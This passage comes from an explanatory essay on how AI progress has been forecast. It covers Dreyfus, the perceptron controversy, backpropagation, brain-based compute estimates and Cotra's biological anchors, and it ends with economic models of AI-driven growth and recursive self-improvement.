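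Papert was less convincing about stagnation. He compared AI to aviation, in which the pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes while later specialists worked on metals or mathematics. An amateur, he wrote, mistakes this maturity for standing still. That can happen, but researchers in a field that really was stuck could make the same argument. Papert dated his memo January 1968, two months after Simon's deadline, yet in his chapter defending Simon he does not discuss why the chess forecast had failed. His own view implied that ten years had been too short. He thought that a truly intelligent system would have to be very large, and that the main obstacles were money and a shortage of talented people.

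Dreyfus had made one claim about timing and another about permanent limits. Papert's best arguments all concerned the limits.

### How well Dreyfus did

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) describe Dreyfus as an intelligent outsider with no apparent expertise in AI, and call his predictions astonishingly prescient for 1965. He was right that optimism about AI would fade, and often for the right reasons, such as the difficulty of ambiguous language and the role of unconscious processes in recognising objects. His main fault, in their view, was taking his conclusions to extremes.

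They also think people in 1965 would have been justified in finding his view implausible, because he was contradicting the experts and his case rested mainly on his own judgement. In their view, AI researchers should still have admitted that he might be right and watched whether the cycle of success and disappointment continued.

This grade is informal. Armstrong and his co-authors assessed famous predictions, and Dreyfus is probably famous because part of what he said came true. Critics who were just as confident but entirely wrong have mostly been forgotten, so an assessment of famous predictions would tend to leave them out.

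The grade also depends on which question is scored. Suppose Dreyfus had given a 5% chance that a digital computer would be chess champion by 1967, and the same chance that one would ever be. These numbers are invented, and he conceded that the obstacle in chess was practical, not one of principle. His Brier score would be 0.0025 on the 1967 question and 0.9025 on the one without a deadline.

His claims about what digital computers could not do have mostly failed. Computers beat the best human players at chess in 1997 and at go in 2016. Armstrong and colleagues note that by 2014 computers could translate most passages understandably and had beaten people at *Jeopardy!*, a quiz full of wordplay. Digital computers now also run language models that hold long conversations in ordinary language and image software that recognises varied and distorted patterns.

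Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, which no human player does. Dreyfus may have been right about how people play chess, but he was wrong to conclude that a machine would need the same ability. His own paper included evidence against that conclusion, since Hao Wang's program had proved all 52 of the *Principia* theorems in under five minutes without heuristics, by methods quite unlike human thought. Simon had made a similar mistake by expecting strong computer chess to depend on the heuristics of human masters.

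Dreyfus was more accurate about language and perception, where programs built from explicit rules never came close to human performance. The systems that eventually succeeded learn from examples and came out of a line of research that Papert dismissed in the same memo.

### The perceptron and exclusive-or

Papert thought that Dreyfus's followers had a mirror image in "romantic" researchers, who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected or self-organising machines. Papert himself thought that intelligence comes from knowledge and operations on it. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother later described a similar split between two schools of AI. One used logic and treated minds and computers as systems that manipulate symbols, while the other used statistics and tried to simulate neurons.

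Rosenblatt belonged to the school that simulated neurons. In 1958 he proposed the perceptron as a model of how the brain stores and organises information. A simple perceptron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. It gives the output 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

and 0 otherwise, where θ is a threshold. To train it, one shows it examples and adjusts the weights and the threshold after each mistake. *Connectionism & The Perceptron Controversy* describes the theorem that made this attractive: if there are any weights that classify all the examples correctly, the training procedure will find such weights in a finite number of steps.

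For some simple tasks no such weights exist. Exclusive-or is the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A perceptron that computed it would have to satisfy four inequalities:

| x₁ | x₂ | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Because θ is not negative, 2θ ≥ θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights and threshold will work.

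An extra layer solves the problem. One unit outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, meaning at least one input is on, and another outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, meaning both are. A final unit subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 if the result exceeds 0.5. This network computes exclusive-or in all four cases. But in the 1960s nobody had an accepted general way to train the middle units, because when the final answer is wrong, it is not obvious which of them caused the error.

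### What Minsky and Papert proved

In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Papert and his MIT colleague Marvin Minsky proved much more than the result about exclusive-or. They studied machines with a fixed layer of units, each connected to some of the inputs, followed by a single layer of adjustable weights. They asked how much of the input each fixed unit would need.

They proved that a perceptron can compute parity (whether an odd number of its n inputs are on) only if at least one fixed unit receives all n inputs. Exclusive-or is parity with two inputs.

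To see why, suppose a perceptron computes the parity of n inputs and no unit depends on more than k of them. Reordering the inputs never changes the correct answer, so the weighted sum averaged over every possible order is still on the correct side of the threshold. This average is a polynomial of degree at most k in m, the number of inputs that are on. It must be at or below the threshold when m is 0, above it when m is 1, at or below it when m is 2, and so on up to n. That requires n crossings, but a polynomial of degree k can cross a horizontal line at most k times, so k must be at least n.

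Minsky and Papert also proved that a perceptron cannot determine whether a figure is in one piece unless its units take input from more and more points as the picture grows. This requirement removes the perceptron's main attraction, which was that it could reach a global judgement by adding up small local observations.

Minsky and Papert had no comparable theorem about networks with several trainable layers. Their "intuitive judgement" was that extending perceptrons in this way would be "sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem.

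### How the subject closed

Many readers mistook the conjecture about multilayer networks in *Perceptrons* for a proven result. Papert (1988) retold the standard history as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial. In that tale, people read the book as proof that neural networks were dead, although it had shown serious limits only in single-layer networks.

In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1996) examines how this reading took hold. According to the official history, Minsky and Papert had shown that progress with neural networks was impossible, so researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran argues that this version arose because symbolic AI was becoming an established field, with its own system for distributing money and authority, and its position needed justifying. Specialists had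 more room to disagree, since they could accept all of Minsky and Papert's theorems and see them either as a reason to stop or as a reason to look for a way to train more layers.

Triple Ampersand (2020) describes how the sociologists Olazaran and Trevor Pinch distinguish between the "official-history" and "research-area" accounts of a controversy. The essay also reports a common belief that the book led to about 15 years without AI research. That belief exaggerates even the official history, because symbolic AI research continued throughout the period.

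Funding also mattered. According to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, Olazaran quotes Marvin Denicoff of the US Office of Naval Research on the gap between his office's support for Rosenblatt and the much larger sums that ARPA, a defence research agency, gave to symbolic AI. But the book and the funding cannot explain everything. In *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, Olazaran (1993) calls the training of multilayer networks a "reverse salient", a lagging part that holds up the rest of a technology. He traces the end of the controversy in three groups. Before the book appeared, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had turned to signal processing, and researchers at the nearby Stanford Research Institute had moved into robotics and symbolic AI. Rosenblatt, who led the third group, died in a boating accident in 1971.

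Work on the missing training method already existed. The course timeline *Historical Context and Timeline* lists a 1965 Soviet method for training networks one layer at a time and Shun'ichi Amari's 1967 proposal for training all layers by gradually reducing the error. Amari published in Japanese, and few Western researchers knew of his proposal until much later. A forecaster who asked only American AI researchers in 1970 would probably have missed both.

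### The return in 1986

Two psychologists, David Rumelhart and James McClelland, led the group that made neural networks respectable again. They wanted to explain human memory, perception and language, and in 1986 they published two volumes on what they called parallel distributed processing. That same year Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential account of backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers. Hinton, who later made the radiology forecast, had a first degree in experimental psychology.

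Backpropagation replaces the perceptron's abrupt threshold with a smooth curve. With a threshold, a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the output, so a mistake gives no clue about what to change. With a smooth curve every small change has some effect, and calculus gives its size. If w is a weight leading into a middle unit with output h, y is the network's final output and E is the error, then

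∂E/∂w = (∂E/∂y) × (∂y/∂h) × (∂h/∂w).

The program calculates this for every weight, moves each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process many times. In one demonstration, the group's network learned exclusive-or.

Minsky and Papert had been right to suspect that something would be lost with extra layers, because backpropagation lacks the perceptron's guarantee of finding correct weights whenever they exist. In practice it works well enough, and programmers now use it to train language models and radiology software. Olazaran notes that people rewrote the official history of the dispute after the revival.

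Psychology deserves only part of the credit. The psychologists had their own reasons to keep working on networks when most AI researchers had given up, but the solution came from calculus, and its later success depended on much faster computers. A forecaster in 1970 could have found out that nobody had shown multilayer networks would fail, but she could not have found evidence in psychology that they would work, because nobody had discovered that the brain learns by backpropagation.

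Dreyfus was right that AI would take much longer than Simon expected, and Rosenblatt was right to think that networks of simple units were worth pursuing. But a forecaster could not simply have trusted outsiders, because the two positions conflict. Dreyfus said that digital computers could not recognise varied patterns, and Rosenblatt's successors got them to do it. Insiders were also right about important things. Minsky and Papert's theorems still hold, and Papert was right to ask what a computer a million times larger could do. Historians also tend to choose disputes in which the outsider proved right, so these two cases are weak evidence of how often that happens. Even Armstrong and colleagues, who admire Dreyfus, say that predictions by non-expert outsiders are usually wrong.

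## Neuroscience in forecasts of when human-level AI arrives

Later forecasters made Papert's question about bigger computers more precise by asking how large a computer must be to match a human brain. If neuroscientists can determine that size, and computing keeps getting cheaper at a steady rate, a forecaster can work out when such a computer will be affordable.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made some of the best-known early estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain. In one from 1998, he started with the retina, because engineers had already written programs that detect edges and movement much as it does. He estimated that matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger, so he estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

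Forecasts of this kind gave very different dates. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

A computer as powerful as a brain is useless without the right program, and finding that program takes computing power too. Ajeya Cotra, who later built a much more detailed model, made this criticism in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*. In machine learning, the extra computing power goes into training. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many, to train.

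### Counting the brain's operations

Joseph Carlsmith and Cotra both worked for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know how soon advanced AI might arrive. Carlsmith, whose background was in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to match what the brain can do. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication.

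Carlsmith relied most on estimates of how much computation it would take to imitate the brain's parts. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second. If imitating each signal takes 1 to 10 operations, the total is between 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Complicated processes inside the nerve cells may add to this, but a brain has about a thousand times fewer cells than synapses, so each cell would need about a thousand times as many operations as a synapse to make a big difference. He found a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible.

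Carlsmith used other methods mainly as checks. One, like Moravec's, scales up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate. He gave it less weight because it is unclear what the visual cortex is doing, or how far the rest of the brain resembles the retina. Another uses the physical limit on erasing information, which takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it cannot erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith put the chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. He mentioned a fourth method, based on how much information moves around the brain, but did not check it in detail.

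Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. He also warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates. In 2020, ten graphics processors at about $10,000 each could supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If Carlsmith was right, developing the software was a bigger obstacle than the price of running it.

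### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020, and when somebody would be able to afford it. She defined TAI as AI that would make the world economy double about every two and a half years instead of every 25.

For most of her estimates she used this formula:

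training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it handles as much information as a person does in one second. Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times Carlsmith's central figure, partly because engineers' designs are often less efficient than evolution's. P is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, about 3 × 10¹⁴. KP^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs, with K and α estimated from machine-learning research.

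H is the effective horizon, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A few words may be enough for a program that answers customers' calls, but a program that plans long projects could need years. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, so she used three versions. Her central value for the medium horizon, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, corresponds to about 10¹⁴ training examples of roughly nine hours each, or nearly 100 billion years of experience.

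She called her reference points biological anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists them with the probability that she gave to each:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs by age 32, after adjustments | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with H up to about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
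| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with H up to about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with H up to about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

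To turn these totals into a date, Cotra needed three more estimates, none of which came from neuroscience. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that from 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She also assumed that better algorithms would reduce the computation needed, at a rate and down to a limit that depended on the anchor.

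For the medium horizon, she assumed that the requirement would halve every two years until it had fallen a thousandfold, to 3 × 10³¹, which takes until about 2040. Her starting point for 2025 was a billion-dollar training run at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, or 4 × 10²⁶ in all. Falling prices multiply this by 1.32 a year and rising budgets by 1.41, so together they multiply it by about 1.87. After 18 years the affordable amount is

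4 × 10²⁶ × 1.87¹⁸ ≈ 3 × 10³¹,

which gives a date of 2043, or slightly later because of the ceiling on spending.

Cotra combined all the anchors to estimate a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median arrival date of about 2050, as she recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022).

### What happened when models passed the lifetime anchor

A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, performs

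10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴

operations in total. Google's language model PaLM passed this number in 2022, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵, or 20 times the brain's total.

GPT-4 could not do most of what an educated adult can do at a desk, and it did not make the economy double every two and a half years. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, the training methods of the time therefore used computation much less efficiently than a growing child does. This conclusion depends on the figure, because a brain at the top of his range, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, would perform 10²⁶ operations in 32 years, more than were used to train GPT-4.

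GPT-4's shortcomings barely weaken Cotra's forecast, because she had never taken 10²⁴ at face value. She thought that if this figure were right, much earlier systems, such as the StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, would have been surprisingly likely to be transformative. Her median for this anchor was 10²⁸, about 500 times GPT-4's total, and she gave the anchor a weight of only 5%. GPT-4's shortcomings are evidence against the simple claim that matching a lifetime of brain activity is enough, but they provide little evidence about the other anchors, which all require far more computation.

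### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and machines use computation so differently that the amount a brain needs is no guide to how much a machine would need. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted that human-level AI would arrive in the year computers could first draw 20 watts. He also expected researchers to discover new methods that would make calculations based on 2020 methods irrelevant.

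Carlsmith partly anticipated this. He claimed that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough for someone who has the right software, not that it is the minimum a machine could need or that it is in some sense equivalent to a brain. The comparison with electric power is also a little unfair, since by 2020 researchers had measured how neural networks improve with more training computation.

Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky defended her model in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on Cold Takes, as the best available way to estimate a date. In a follow-up, he argued that it bounds the date rather than pinpointing it. That is a reasonable use of a model whose estimate of the computation needed for training spans about 22 orders of magnitude. But bounds that wide do not help much with the decisions Open Philanthropy wanted to make, which were about the next 20 years. Many readers also remembered the median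 rather than the bounds.

Scott Alexander revisited the dispute in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thinks nothing since 2020 has amounted to the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky expected, and that progress has mostly come from the growth in computation that Cotra described. Yudkowsky did better on the date. He thought AI would arrive before the 2050s, either because deep learning (the training of large neural networks) would succeed quickly or because researchers would find something better in the meantime. Quick success through deep learning now looks more likely than it did in 2020.

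### Which parameter was wrong

Alexander considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. He reports that Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, but badly wrong about algorithms. She assumed their efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but the measured rate was about 200%, a tripling every year.

Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component of the model. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown of image-recognition programs. By 2019 the best program needed about 44 times less computation than one from 2012 to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers cannot yet work on it directly, as they can on a narrow task with a clear score.

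Her slower rate comes to roughly one doubling of efficiency every two and a half years. Over five years, the gap between that and tripling every year becomes very large:

| Assumption | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency doubles every 2.5 years | 1.32 times | 4 times |
| Efficiency doubles every 16 months | 1.68 times | about 13 times |
| Efficiency triples every year | 3 times | 243 times |

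Cotra's adjustment accounts for only a small part of the error. Even if she had used Hernandez and Brown's rate unchanged, her five-year figure would have been about 18 times too low. Alexander attributes the error to efficiency improving much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple gains, and to matching the image recognition of 2012 being an easy task by 2019. The study's rate did not transfer to the forecast, but both came from AI research.

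In the medium-horizon calculation, Cotra's limit on total algorithmic progress mattered as much as her rate. At the faster rate, with efficiency tripling every year from 2020, and with no limit, the affordable amount of computation meets the requirement in about 2032 instead of 2043. If the limit stays, the requirement falls by the permitted factor of 1,000 by 2026 and then stops falling, so the date is still 2043.

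Alexander suggests that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought her forecast very close to current ones. His evidence is weaker than it appears, because it comes from John Crox's 2025 *Takeoff speeds update*, which tests a later model by Tom Davidson that allows for AI speeding up AI research. When Crox updated the figures for both algorithms and computation, the model's date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. To reach about 2030, he also had to revise the estimate of how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already automate.

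### Was the neuroscience at fault?

Alexander thinks the choice of anchors made little difference, because the very high and very low ones roughly cancelled out and a model that kept only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would have given nearly the same dates. He also says the short-horizon anchor has been ruled out, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds and the systems are still not transformative. This seems to confuse the length of a task with Cotra's "horizon", which is how long it takes to tell whether a change to the AI model has helped. She expected models trained on short horizons to be able to do some longer jobs.

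Nobody can yet judge how good Carlsmith's estimate was, because nobody knows how much computation transformative AI will take. If he was wrong by a factor of 100, which his own range allows, the medium-horizon date would move by at least six or seven years in either direction. The borrowed neuroscience could therefore still contain a large error, although the largest error measured so far is in a parameter from AI's own field.

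The lifetime anchor also looks less plausible if efficiency triples every year. Cotra's adjusted median of 10²⁸ would then have fallen to about 4 × 10²⁵ by 2025, only twice the computation GPT-4 used. Developers have since trained models with more computation than that, and the economy is not yet doubling every two and a half years. This isn't conclusive, because new technology takes time to spread, but her low weight on the anchor looks sensible.

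Cotra and her colleagues had worked hardest on the evidence from outside AI research. Carlsmith wrote a long report on the brain, while the estimate of algorithmic progress was based mainly on one paper about image classifiers. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained at the time that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". Marius Hobbhahn also expected faster algorithmic progress, and his *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* gives 2025 to 2040 as the most likely period for transformative AI. According to Alexander, Hobbhahn thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency. If Cotra had used a range for algorithmic efficiency, as she did for the brain, she might have noticed how much her forecast depended on it.

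A commenter on Astral Codex Ten's retrospective suggests a less charitable explanation, that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance and Cotra would have changed some other parameter to keep the date respectable if the rate for algorithms had been different. Alexander replies that Cotra had little choice, because only one study of algorithmic progress existed. That is slightly too strong, since she also knew of an older survey of six areas of computing, though it pointed to similar or slower progress. The commenter's better argument is that Cotra shortened her forecast in 2022 for about five reasons, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, so the model had room for an earlier date. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, recalls putting his own values into her spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. Forecasters can use a model this flexible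 to organise their judgements, but it can do little to correct them.

Epoch AI's later *Direct Approach Interactive Model* estimates the required computation from scaling laws, the measured relationship between an AI model's performance and the resources used to train it. It does not use evidence about the brain, but it still needs a figure for algorithmic progress.

Current estimates of that figure mostly fall between three and four times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three of them:

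| Source | Time for the computation needed to halve | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 8 months | about 180 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 7.5 months | about 240 times |
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | 6 months | about 1,000 times |

Amodei's figure is a guess, and Gundlach and colleagues inferred theirs from the falling prices of openly available models. Epoch AI's estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over five years, the gain would be about 20 times at 14 months and about 4,000 times at 5 months. Any forecast that uses a single number for algorithmic progress therefore omits a great deal of uncertainty.

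### The brain as a guide to alignment

Neuroscience may also help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, wants to know how the brain gives a learning system its goals. An essay in Asterisk describes his theory that the brain has a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem.

The learning subsystem consists mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It starts with almost no useful knowledge and gradually builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed by genes. It produces innate reactions and the signals that train the learning subsystem, such as the pleasure of food or company.

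The theory has to explain how fixed circuits can respond to things that were absent during human evolution. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires feels ashamed, though her brainstem has no concept of a colleague. Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains hundreds or thousands of circuits called Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular reaction of the steering subsystem, which links that reaction to learned concepts. A baby laughs when tickled because the hypothalamus detects slight danger in a safe setting. As the child grows up, a Thought Assessor learns which more abstract situations have the same mixture of danger and safety, and she starts to laugh at jokes.

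Some findings fit the theory. A 2023 study found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put most of its detailed instructions there. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches a song the bird has memorised, so a reward can depend on something learned. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which suggests many separate training signals. None of this shows that Thought Assessors exist, and according to the essay, Byrnes has not fully worked out their biology.

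If developers build AI with a similar design, they will have to write its steering subsystem themselves, and a poor choice of signals could produce a capable system with selfish goals. Studying how human brains develop kindness or guilt might help them choose better. Byrnes expects developers to build AI this way because he doubts that large language models will reach general intelligence. He concedes that if he's wrong about that, his theory is of little use to AI safety.

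Others think machine learning has already captured what matters about the cortex. The neuroscientist and AI researcher Beren Millidge has written that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Those who agree point out that several quite different network designs now perform about as well as the transformer, the standard design for language models, and infer that scale matters more than any undiscovered principle. Sceptics answer that the designs may all share a limitation, and that brains and networks may resemble each other only because both pick up simple regularities in the world.

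This objection seriously weakens Byrnes's forecast that AI will need a new design, but it weakens his ideas about steering much less. The cortex belongs to the learning subsystem, and the Asterisk essay says that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but argues that they have paid too little attention to the signals that determine what a system learns. A machine with a perfect copy of the cortex's learning method would still need such signals, and developers would still have to choose them.

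## Economists and AI experts on growth

Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on economic growth, but her model only forecast when somebody could afford to train it. Whether such a system would make the economy double every two and a half years is a question for economists, and most of them don't expect it to. A growth forecast depends on both what AI will be able to do and how economies respond to new technology. Economists and AI researchers each have to borrow one of these parts from the other field, and either can go wrong by borrowing it carelessly.

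### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would add over ten years to total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. By a standard approximation called Hulten's theorem, the gain is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, multiplied by the average saving in cost on those tasks:

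4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%.

"The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (Acemoglu, 2024) estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. It multiplies the share of tasks affected, 4.6%, by the average cost saving on those tasks, 14.4%. The 4.6% assumes that language models of GPT-4's generation could greatly speed up about 19.9% of tasks, and that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years. The 14.4% comes from two early experiments, on professional writing and customer support, in which AI tools saved an average of 27% of the labour. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of such tasks, so the saving in total cost is about half as large.

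The 19.9% and the 27% describe what AI could do in about 2023 or earlier, so they went out of date as the models improved. Acemoglu thought his result was, if anything, too high. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that his evidence on savings came mostly from tasks that are fairly easy for AI, and that he expected smaller savings on complex tasks that depend on context.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) puts newer numbers into the same kind of formula. In its experiments on consulting, data analysis and management, people with AI were 1.81 times as productive as people without it, and AI progress cut the time a task took by a further 8% a year. Five years of this would make people with AI about 2.75 times as productive, a gain of 175%. With labour at 57% of costs, the paper calculates

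19.9% × 175% × 57% ≈ 20%,

which is 30 times Acemoglu's figure.

Better AI accounts for only a small part of the difference. The newer calculation leaves out the question of which tasks firms would find it profitable to automate. It also uses the gain in productivity where Acemoglu used the saving in cost. Someone who is 2.75 times as productive does the same job in 36% of the time, which saves 64% of the labour, not 175%. With both changes reversed, the result is

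19.9% × 23% × 64% × 57% ≈ 1.7%,

or two and a half times Acemoglu's figure. The 23% may be out of date too, since AI has become cheaper to run, but even without it the gain would be about 7%. The formula is also only an approximation and becomes less accurate for large changes, because people do more of a task when it gets cheaper.

A more serious objection is that the formula covers only existing tasks becoming cheaper. According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, Acemoglu dismisses AI's effect on research in a single sentence, but even a modest shift towards research that relies on computing could double the rate of productivity growth.

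### The case for explosive growth

Research is central to the argument that AI could cause explosive economic growth. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson asked whether the world economy might grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. In a shorter summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), he notes that the economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30% a year, it would double every two or three years.

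Output per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, but the world economy's growth has sped up enormously over the past 10,000 years. Davidson explains both with one theory. For most of history, extra output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better technology raised output again. This feedback loop ended when richer societies began to have fewer children, because extra output no longer produced extra workers. If AI could do people's work, an economy could once again turn output into workers, this time by building computers.

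The theory depends on AI replacing people in almost everything, including research. The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, found it balanced, but he later stressed that a few slow steps can hold research back. If AI instantly finishes the steps that fill 80% of a project's time, the other 20% takes as long as before, so the project goes only five times as fast. A 2026 model by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, slowly improving human labour holds growth back even when AI can automate both production and research.

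### Returns to research

A narrower version of the explosive-growth argument concerns only AI software. If AI can do AI research, better AI will produce still better AI, and the process may speed up. Whether it does depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. (Software is more efficient if it needs less computation for the same performance.) To double efficiency, the total must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling their efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much of it. Research then goes twice as fast after every doubling, and each doubling takes

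2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the results are as follows:

| r | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long as the last | about 3 years |
| 1 | as long as the last | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | about 27 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, and a fairly small difference in r determines whether they take three years or a generation.

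This calculation ignores the chips that researchers need for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. If the supply of chips is fixed, extra AI researchers may have to queue for them. Suppose doubling AI labour multiplies the speed of research by only 2^s, where s is between 0 and 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − s) times as long as the last. With r = 1.2 and an illustrative s of 0.5, the factor is 1.26, so progress slows down even though r is above 1. Progress speeds up only if r is greater than 1/s.

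Nobody has a good estimate of s. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can replace experimental computing, but their results were inconclusive. More efficient software may ease the shortage of computing by reducing how much each experiment needs. But Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that some improvements are useful only with a lot of computing power.

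### Whether AI progress already sustains itself

Cunningham and his co-authors, most of whom are economists at universities, tried to find out whether AI progress would now keep speeding up without any growth in staff or chips. In their model, it would if

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1.

The return to research plays the same role as r. They put it at about 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while AI companies' staff and chips have also roughly tripled. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and estimate the last term at 6.5. The middle term must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

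Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and the staff probably overestimated the gain. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, but that it seems to be getting stronger and could soon be strong enough.

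The conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, the number that Cotra got wrong. The estimates in the paper include 2.5 times a year for the initial training of the largest models and 10 times a year for all stages of development together. If research effort triples every year in each case, the threshold changes a great deal:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
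|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

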